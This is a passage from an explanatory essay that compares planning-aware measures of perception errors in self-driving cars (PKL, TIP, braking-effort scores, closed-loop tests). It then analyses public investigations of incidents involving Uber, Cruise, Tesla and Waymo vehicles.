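Li and Yang use geometry to separate the part of an error that matters. They treat the error as a curve across the road, the perceived probability of each cone position minus its true probability. A second curve gives the difference in cost between the two manoeuvres at each position. Projecting the first curve onto the second, as one would project one arrow onto another, gives the planning-critical error. The remainder is the planning-invariant error, which has no effect on the choice between these two manoeuvres. Only the overlap of the two curves changes the preference:

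change in preference = Σ over positions (perceived probability − true probability) × (cost of braking − cost of driving on)

The cost difference is −5 when the cone is inside the car's path and +5 when it is outside, so moving the cone from outside to inside changes the preference by −5 − 5 = −10.

In this example, a third of the error is planning-critical and two-thirds is planning-invariant, measured by the squared size of the curves. These shares don't indicate how serious the error is, because on a road 12 m wide the same misplacement would be only one-sixth planning-critical, but the car would brake just as hard. The change in preference is more useful because it is −10 on both roads.

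A perception error can also strengthen the preference for the right manoeuvre. Suppose the cone could be anywhere within 1.5 m of the centre line. Braking is then better than driving on by about 1.7. If the perception system is overconfident and narrows the range to within half a metre, that margin grows to 5, but braking was already the right choice.

### Comparing plans with PKL

The cone calculation requires the planner's cost function. Philion, Kar and Fidler's measure, Planning KL-Divergence (PKL), instead uses a neural network that predicts where the ego vehicle will go. The network makes one prediction from the true objects and another from the detected ones, and PKL measures how much they differ:

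PKL = Σ over future moments D(P ‖ Q)

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ over positions P × log(P / Q)

P is the probability of each position given the true objects, and Q is the probability given the detected objects. A perfect detector scores 0. Suppose the network, given the true objects, assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A phantom car behind the vehicle leaves these probabilities unchanged, so D is 0. If a phantom car ahead swaps them, D is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76.

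The network was trained on 1.2 million trajectories of cars in nuScenes. It takes a map and the objects from the past two seconds and predicts the next four seconds on a grid of 30 cm squares. Although its training didn't specify which errors matter, PKL rises more when a detector misses close or fast vehicles than when it misses distant or slow ones, while NDS hardly changes. For one leading detector, the scene with the worst PKL contained a false detection right in front of the ego vehicle, which made a truck ahead seem to be reversing.

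Philion and colleagues then checked PKL against people's judgements. They showed Mechanical Turk workers two-second animations of the same scene with two different sets of artificial errors, and asked which set was more dangerous. Each set included small shifts in position, size and direction, a 5% chance of missing each object, and one phantom object per frame. The researchers selected 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked the two sets differently. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses.

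That is about ten responses per scene, but the paper does not give the number of raters, so a few people may have provided many of the answers. Some may also have misunderstood the task, since one commented that the car "runs into an object". NDS was also at a disadvantage, because it describes a whole dataset and the researchers had to approximate it for a single short scene. The 79% is good evidence that NDS does not capture some things people notice, but it does not show how often PKL is right, because the study left out every scene where the two scores agreed.

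### When a small change of path is worse than a large one

Li and Yang object that PKL measures how much a plan changes, not how much worse it gets. A car that takes a long detour around a cone that isn't there has changed its path a lot but done little harm. If the cone is real but slightly out of place in the scene estimate, the car may move over only a little and hit it. And if an obstacle can be passed equally well on either side, an error that makes the car switch sides changes the whole path without making it any worse.

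Their own score, TIP, takes the manoeuvre that is best in the true scene and finds the largest drop in its preference over any alternative:

TIP = lowest value, over all alternatives, of (preference with detected objects − preference with true objects)

It is 0 if no preference falls. For the misplaced cone it is −10.

One case from QCraft's test drives supports the objection. A phantom car appeared close in front of a slow-moving test car that was already braking gently for a real vehicle. The planned path hardly changed, and PKL was only 0.8. But the planned jerk went from −0.72 to −76.4 m/s³, far beyond the usual limit of around −1. TIP was −115, but TIP and PKL have different scales, so their scores are not directly comparable.

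Li and Yang also asked 10 drivers to compare scenarios with real perception errors and say which error was worse, using 258 pairs on which the scores disagreed. The drivers sided with TIP over NDS in 82% of cases, over a score that gives more weight to nearby objects in 66%, and over PKL in 61%. The result against NDS is similar to the PKL study's, which used different raters and a different planner. TIP's lead over PKL is modest, and it comes from only 10 drivers judging one company's scenarios.

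TIP can also be very low when the car does nothing unusual. In one artificial scene, two phantom vehicles appeared on either side of the car, which drove straight on as before. PKL was 0.25, while TIP was −62 because passing so close to other vehicles had a high cost. Li and Yang see this as an error that PKL missed. It could have mattered in a slightly different scene, so TIP may be the better warning. But a passenger would have noticed nothing, so PKL seems to be the more accurate measure here of unreasonable manoeuvres that actually happen.

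PKL and TIP results suggest that standard training focuses on the wrong objects. When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds, its NDS tended to rise throughout, but neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh. A score that favours nearby objects also showed little progress on them. Li and Yang attribute this to distant objects, which dominate the training objective because they are numerous and hard to detect.

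### Does a better detector lead to better driving?

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar, Philion, Fidler and colleagues, 2020) calculated PKL for every entry to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between mAP and PKL was 0.93 over all entries but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. Correlations usually fall when the range is narrower. Even so, a team choosing between two strong detectors could well get a different answer from PKL than from mAP.

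PKL also depends heavily on the scene. At night, the mAP of the detector MEGVII fell from 0.53 to 0.37, while its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that emptier roads made planning easier. In rain, both scores got worse. In extreme cases, PKL can also improve as errors are added. It was 217 with 10 phantom cars in a ring 3 m from the ego vehicle but 179 with 30, possibly because the network no longer predicted that the car would move.

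A more direct test is to let a planner drive with each detector's output. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Benchmark*, testing three detectors before and after adapting them to a new car's cameras. Two planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and the learned Diffusion Planner, drove for 16 seconds at a time in a simulation with replayed traffic. A drive succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, broke no rule and did not stall.

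| Vehicle mAP of the detections | PDM-Closed, success | Diffusion Planner, success |
|---|---|---|
| True objects | 89.7% | 56.8% |
| 0.450 | 79.9% | 60.7% |
| 0.446 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| 0.405 | 82.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.346 | 79.9% | 56.1% |
| 0.204 | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| 0.029 | 71.4% | 48.0% |

With PDM-Closed, large improvements in mAP led to better driving, mainly by reducing collisions. But among the three best sets of detections, higher mAP went with slightly worse driving. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with PKL. Even with an mAP of 0.029, the success rate was 71.4%, so many of the drives cannot have depended on accurate detection.

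### When the yardstick has a bad cost

A planner's own weaknesses can distort any measure based on it, as the Diffusion Planner column shows. Diffusion Planner did worse with the true objects than with most of the detections. Adapting one detector raised its mAP from 0.204 to 0.405, which increased PDM-Closed's success by 6.1 points but lowered Diffusion Planner's by 0.5. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Diffusion Planner's own weaknesses limited its success. Someone who tested the detector only with that planner might have missed the improvement.

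The parked van shows how a bad cost can distort the measurement. In the toy cost function, a line weight W of 4 makes the car pass wide when it knows the van's true position, and a W of 11 makes it squeeze past. Suppose the scene estimate now places the van half a metre too near the kerb or half a metre too far into the road:

| Estimated position of the van | Manoeuvre at W = 4 | TIP at W = 4 | Manoeuvre at W = 11 | TIP at W = 11 |
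|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass wide | 0 | squeeze past | 0 |
| Too near the kerb | squeeze past | −5 | squeeze past | 0 |
| Too far into the road | pass wide | −5 | wait | −5 |

With the good cost function, placing the van too near the kerb gets a TIP of −5, as it should, because the error leads the car to squeeze past. With the bad one, the same error gets a perfect 0, because the car would squeeze past anyway and the error only lowers the computed cost of doing so. Placing the van too far into the road makes the badly tuned car wait, which people supposedly prefer to squeezing past, yet TIP penalises the detector for it. PKL has the same weakness because it also uses the planner's behaviour in the true scene as its reference.

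A planner's limits can have a similar effect. Li and Yang simulated a car driving at 14 m/s towards a stationary vehicle that its perception system had missed. With braking capped at 4 m/s² for comfort, the planner needed about 30 m to stop. TIP was worst when the missed vehicle was 30 m away, because detecting it would only just have prevented the crash. At 20 m the score was milder, since the car would have crashed either way. A planner that could brake at 6 m/s² needed only about 20 m, so the comfort limit had made failing to detect a closer vehicle look less serious.

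Li and Yang recommend validating the planner thoroughly first and never comparing scores from different planners. Their own planner had driven about 111 miles per intervention in cities. That suggests it drives well in general, but it cannot show that the costs are right in the particular scene where a detector makes a mistake. Guo and colleagues point out a further problem with PKL's network, which isn't given the car's route and so may be unable to determine which way the car should turn at a junction.

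### Measures that need no planner

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) argues that a measure should penalise catastrophic errors more than harmless ones and should not rely on any specific planner. According to Li and Yang, its proposed method still needs a cost function, with weights learned from human driving.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) avoid cost functions altogether in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. They calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a phantom ahead, the formula is:

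braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car driving at 8 m/s towards a stationary phantom 25 m away would have to brake at about 1.4 m/s². Multiplying the average braking by the phantom's duration gives the needless loss of speed. In one recording, a phantom lasted 19 seconds and never required hard braking, but the needless loss of speed came to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking needed at any moment.

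Counting phantom cars can therefore be misleading. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint produced more of them than AB3DMOT (40,172 compared with 36,239), but CenterPoint's phantoms caused about a third less needless braking in total because they did not last as long. Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below Kaul and colleagues' thresholds for critical errors.

Many of the errors above the thresholds were probably harmless too. The method checks whether a collision is physically possible but does not account for lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path. It also uses recordings in which the car never reacted to the phantom, so the calculated speed losses keep growing. The largest was 200 m/s, which is far faster than any car in traffic travels. The scores are useful for finding errors worth examining, as the researchers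 suggest, but they do not replace closed-loop tests.

Some papers use simpler measures. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only unobstructed objects that matter for planning, and it compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres. If the box around a parked car is slightly rotated, its centre can be in the right place while a corner is in the lane. *EPSM* (2025) combines the risks from errors in detecting objects and lanes into one safety score.

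In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) tried using such a measure in the car itself. They scored each detected object's criticality by its distance, whether its path crosses the car's, and the time to collision. Removing the less critical detections improved one detector's mean PKL from 79.0 to 43.8, but left another's almost unchanged, at 4.10 and 4.08. The test covered only 10 short recordings.

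They also tried keeping every highly critical detection, however uncertain. In one scene this restored a bus that the detector had found but discarded as too doubtful. But overall it added so many phantom objects that the first detector's mean PKL rose to 81.4. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much needless braking is acceptable to avoid hitting a bus. PKL cannot be used to decide this because it has no term for the harm done by a collision, and Ceccarelli and Montecchi say that it does not measure safety.

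### Systems without a reliable object list

All these measures compare a list of detected objects with a list of real ones. An end-to-end system may have no list of detected objects, or may produce one that its planner hardly uses. *Divide and Merge* (2025) improved the perception of two end-to-end systems and found that UniAD's planning benefited more than SparseDrive's, which it attributes to UniAD explicitly using its perception results to avoid collisions.

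When a system does output objects, researchers can check whether it had detected what it hit. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) ran two end-to-end planners in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator that puts another vehicle on a collision course with the self-driving car. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. DiffusionDrive crashed in 7% of scenarios with a stationary vehicle, 57% with an oncoming vehicle and 50% with a vehicle approaching from the side.

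"Detected" is a loose standard here, meaning that the system found the vehicle at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m. A stricter requirement of 70% lowers DiffusionDrive's figure only to 89.3%. But neither standard requires the system to estimate the other vehicle's speed correctly, which matters a great deal when that vehicle is approaching from the side. Some of what the paper calls planning failures could therefore be perception errors.

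Retraining provides the stronger evidence. Seyam and colleagues left perception unchanged and retrained only the planning part of each system, using 50 artificial scenes designed to make that planner crash, each with a safe way out. SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%, so better planning was possible with the same perception. The study tested only two planners in one simulator, and each scene had a single threatening vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists.

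To design those scenes, the researchers also built a version of each planner that receives the true scene instead of camera images. A small added network translates the true objects and lanes into the internal signals that the planning part takes as input. In principle, this would allow a PKL-style comparison for a system with no object list. But for SparseDrive, the modified version's plans differed from the original's by 0.62 m, about as much as the original's differed from the human path. The added network had also learned to reproduce the original perception system's signals, so it may have copied some of that system's mistakes.

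Other failures mix the two causes. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes four failures of a planner that proposes 60 trajectories and picks one. In one, the perception system missed a vehicle that came into view partway through the manoeuvre, and the car hit it. In another, the planner ranked an unsafe trajectory above safe ones it had also proposed. According to the paper, the ranking is the easier of the two to improve.

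Often only the planned path is available for analysis. When Zhu and colleagues tested 13 open-source planners on recordings from a new car, the most common failure was driving into a stopped vehicle as a queue began to move. Nine of the planners did this in at least half of the frames in which the car was waiting in a queue. One cannot tell from the path alone whether a planner missed the vehicle in front or expected it to pull away.

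One way to investigate is to change one input and keep the rest the same. Zhu and colleagues retrained SimWAM, the planner by Zhao and colleagues, on human driving from the new car. When they varied the car's reported acceleration but kept the camera images identical, the plan changed. SimWAM had learned that a car that is starting to brake will usually keep braking, so it slowed down when the human driver did, whatever was on the road. The researchers corrected this by hiding the acceleration in half of the training examples and adding noise to it in the rest. Their test needed no object list, but it showed only which input SimWAM was relying on, not whether the system had also detected the vehicle that the driver was braking for.

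## Investigations of vehicles on public roads

After a crash or a series of traffic violations, investigators can sometimes obtain the car's logs, which outsiders lack, and compare the car's estimate of the scene with the real scene. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and determines their probable causes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls, which for self-driving cars are usually software updates. The manufacturer writes the recall filing, including the description of the defect.

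### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 108 m away. Stopping from there would have taken only gentle braking, of less than 2 m/s². The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's interpretation of her from then on:

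| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
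| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent movement and from a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. An object newly classed as unknown had neither earlier positions nor a goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Although the woman was walking across the road the whole time, the software represented her as a series of new objects that stood still or moved along the next lane.

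The wrong labels need not have been fatal, because a bicycle or a vehicle moving sideways across the lanes would also have been on a collision course. The critical error for planning was therefore the predicted path. Even the correct label might not have prevented the crash, because the NTSB found that the system was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, and a fixed rule then delayed the braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the car waited one second before braking, to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the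 car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But under the jerk limit, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would have made little difference unless Uber had also relaxed the jerk limit.

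Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The official evidence on unexpected braking is therefore indirect here, because Uber suppressed necessary braking while trying to avoid the unexpected kind. Uber's test cars had also been in 37 other crashes and incidents since September 2016. Another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them, but that count does not show whether the test cars had braked unexpectedly.

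The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. While the car was moving, the operator had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she kept her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

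Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even if a crash was unavoidable. According to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB describes the planner's emergency rule but not how the planner scored ordinary trajectories. The case is strong evidence that the software misread the scene and that a fixed rule was harmful, but not that a learned cost was at fault.

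### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise (2024) published an outside review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

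A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and Exponent's estimates imply that a driver would have needed at least 2.2 seconds to react and stop. The taxi's software had been tracking her and the Nissan. It checked whether either would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other.

The taxi's unreasonable manoeuvre was to drive on afterwards. The software had lost track of where the pedestrian was and wrongly registered a side impact. After a side impact, the taxi was supposed to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not recognise the position as valid and the taxi drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera, and the system briefly detected them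 but did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped only when the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others and treated this as a fault.

Pulling over after a minor side collision is usually sensible because it gets the car out of the way of traffic. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Unlike in Tempe, the pedestrian's changing classification made no difference, because the software responded to a collision with any non-vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian. The error that mattered was in the software's estimate of her position. A planner could have allowed for such an error by assigning a high cost to moving after hitting something it could no longer locate.

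Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that Cruise released the annex with heavy redactions, and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The published text reports that the software chose the wrong type of stop but gives few details of how it made that choice.

Cruise's own early accounts were even less complete. Quinn Emanuel's review found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Cruise played the regulators a video but did not mention the dragging aloud. Connection problems may have kept them from seeing the video properly. The review did not establish that anyone intended to mislead the regulators.

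### Tesla's rolling stops, 2022

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla describes a function it designed to let cars pass through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The driver had to enable it in the settings. It also required good visibility, speed limits of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

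Tesla released the function in October 2020 and decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function.

The function saved a little time and copied something that many people do at an empty junction. Of the four kinds of human judgement, it matched what drivers do and perhaps what passengers want, but it was against the law. A planner trained on recordings of ordinary driving could learn the same habit without anyone intending it, and a score based on distance from the human path would reward it. But the filing describes explicit conditions, so this case is evidence about a hand-written rule.

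Incomplete stops seem to have continued after the function was disabled. Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles a year later for faults that included incomplete stops and driving straight on from turn-only lanes.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one, and NHTSA opened a federal inquiry the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the car first stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front while students were getting off. Waymo said that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach. If so, the car failed to perceive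 the signal.

Waymo gave a different explanation for a wider group of cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive off to make room, despite the bus's signal to stop.

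The features had existed before August without causing this, so the wrong priority seems to have done no visible harm until the predictions changed. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose driving past the bus costs 10, and:

cost of waiting = 20 × (estimated probability of blocking the bus)

If the estimated probability is 20%, waiting costs 4 and the car stays put. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 70%, waiting costs 14 and the car drives past. Better predictions would hide the problem again, but it would return whenever the car really was in the way. Raising the cost of driving past above 20 would remove it. Waymo likewise changed the priorities, so that the software no longer put moving out of the way ahead of waiting for the bus. Engineers who had tested the old priorities only with the old predictions could easily have missed the fault.

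Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, but its cars continued to pass buses. By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 cases and Atlanta's schools had documented nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

At least one of the later cases had another cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The planner was acting on a person's false description of the scene. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the worker answered.

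The NTSB added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its inquiry (Talk1370, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Its inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, so the public record does not yet explain most of them.

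Some journalists have connected the violations with a change in driving style. Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, writes that Waymo had begun reprogramming its cars to drive more aggressively, but quotes no company statement saying so. In the recall filing, Waymo mentions the change in prediction but not assertiveness. The timing suggests a connection, but Tesla's rolling stop is much better evidence of a company choosing humanlike behaviour that the law forbids.

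### Floods and freeway construction, 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that could do the same on faster roads.

This case comes closer than Waymo's others to a correct scene estimate followed by a bad manoeuvre, but the filing does not give the probability the software assigned to the water being impassable. If that probability was 5%, the estimate was at fault, whereas if it was 60% and the car still drove on, the cost of entering the water was too low or the cost of stopping too high. Waymo's first remedy does not show which was at fault either, because it only kept the cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding while the company worked on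 a permanent fix.

Waymo's next recall, of 3,871 vehicles, came after its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of these cases were in Phoenix in April, when the cars did not recognise the closures and drove past signs at the ramps. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the Bay Area cases to the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. It does not name the other hazards or say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

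The update addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

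On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The department will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the recent construction-zone cases.

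A passenger can see such an episode quite differently. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade recalls that the car sped up in a construction zone in May, with warning lights and police ahead. Slade expected to die. The car eventually left the highway, and the ride ended without a crash.

### A child in Santa Monica, 2026

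A collision on 23 January 2026 is harder to judge than the cases above, in which the car clearly did something it should not have done. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In its preliminary facts, the NTSB confirms the initial speed and reports minor injuries.

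Waymo also says that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison is evidence that the car reacted well, but it does not show whether a careful driver would already have been driving more slowly on a street with children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car. NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and Blad reports that the inquiry will examine how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

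If the car was going too fast, the fault would lie in how the planner weighs delay against the risk of hitting someone it cannot yet see. Comparing detected objects with real ones would not reveal this fault, because the car detected the child immediately. Hindsight also makes the case hard to judge, because the same approach at 17 mph would have drawn no attention if she had stayed on the pavement.

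### What the records can attribute

Public records contain much stronger evidence of misread scenes and bad manoeuvres than of faults in learned costs. An investigator can check an estimated position against a video or a measurement on the road, but has no similar measurement for a cost. To show that the cost was wrong, an investigator would need the cost formula or a replay of the same moment with the scene estimate corrected. Volvo ran a broadly similar test when it simulated the Tempe crash, but it used a different braking system instead of Uber's planner.

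Where the records identify a rule, people wrote it, as with Uber's delay in braking and Tesla's rolling stop. When Waymo writes that its software wrongly "prioritized" one thing over another, that could describe a learned weight, a weight that an engineer set, or a fixed rule that overrode both. The remedy does not show which it was, since a company can correct a learned cost by adding a rule on top of it. A single planner can also use both kinds of cost. Motional's TreeIRL uses a hand-written cost to guide its search and a learned one to make the final choice.

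The records also capture overly bold driving more readily than overly timid driving. Cameras on school buses catch cars that fail to wait, and regulators investigate collisions. A car that waits for a minute behind a parked van it could have passed causes no damage and receives no citation, so these cases cannot show whether self-driving cars are more often too bold or too timid.

### Incidents and miles driven

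Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to NHTSA figures in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that rate, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the school-bus defect, from 25 September to 14 November, come to about one per 1.2 million miles. Miles are a poor basis for comparison because most involve no school bus.

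Waymo says that it is safer than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying that human drivers in Austin used to pass school buses illegally more than 10,000 times a year. Waymo's cars did so 23 times in half a school year. If human drivers did so about 5,000 times in the same period, Waymo's cars had a lower violation rate only if they made up more than about one in 200 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Neither Waymo's statement nor the district's count gives that share.

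The evidence on crashes is more favourable. Potter reports Waymo's claim that it has 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 82% fewer with any injury. Both figures come from the company, but NPR notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support its claim to be safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled over a year as the company put more cars on the road.

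For a smaller fleet, even a rate can be nearly uninformative. Quinn Emanuel describes the San Francisco crash as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. One injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate between about one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million.

Self-driving cars can also have a low crash rate while often driving unreasonably. The school-bus violations that led to Waymo's recall caused no collisions, and Tesla knew of none caused by its cars' rolling stops, so these manoeuvres would not affect a crash rate. In June 2026, CNN looked for dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, whether or not they ended in a crash. It found hundreds of alleged cases, including cars that ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations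 of its self-driving cars*. Waymo called these largely isolated incidents among rides that are overwhelmingly uneventful. Testing that claim would require counting the same manoeuvres per mile for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same streets.
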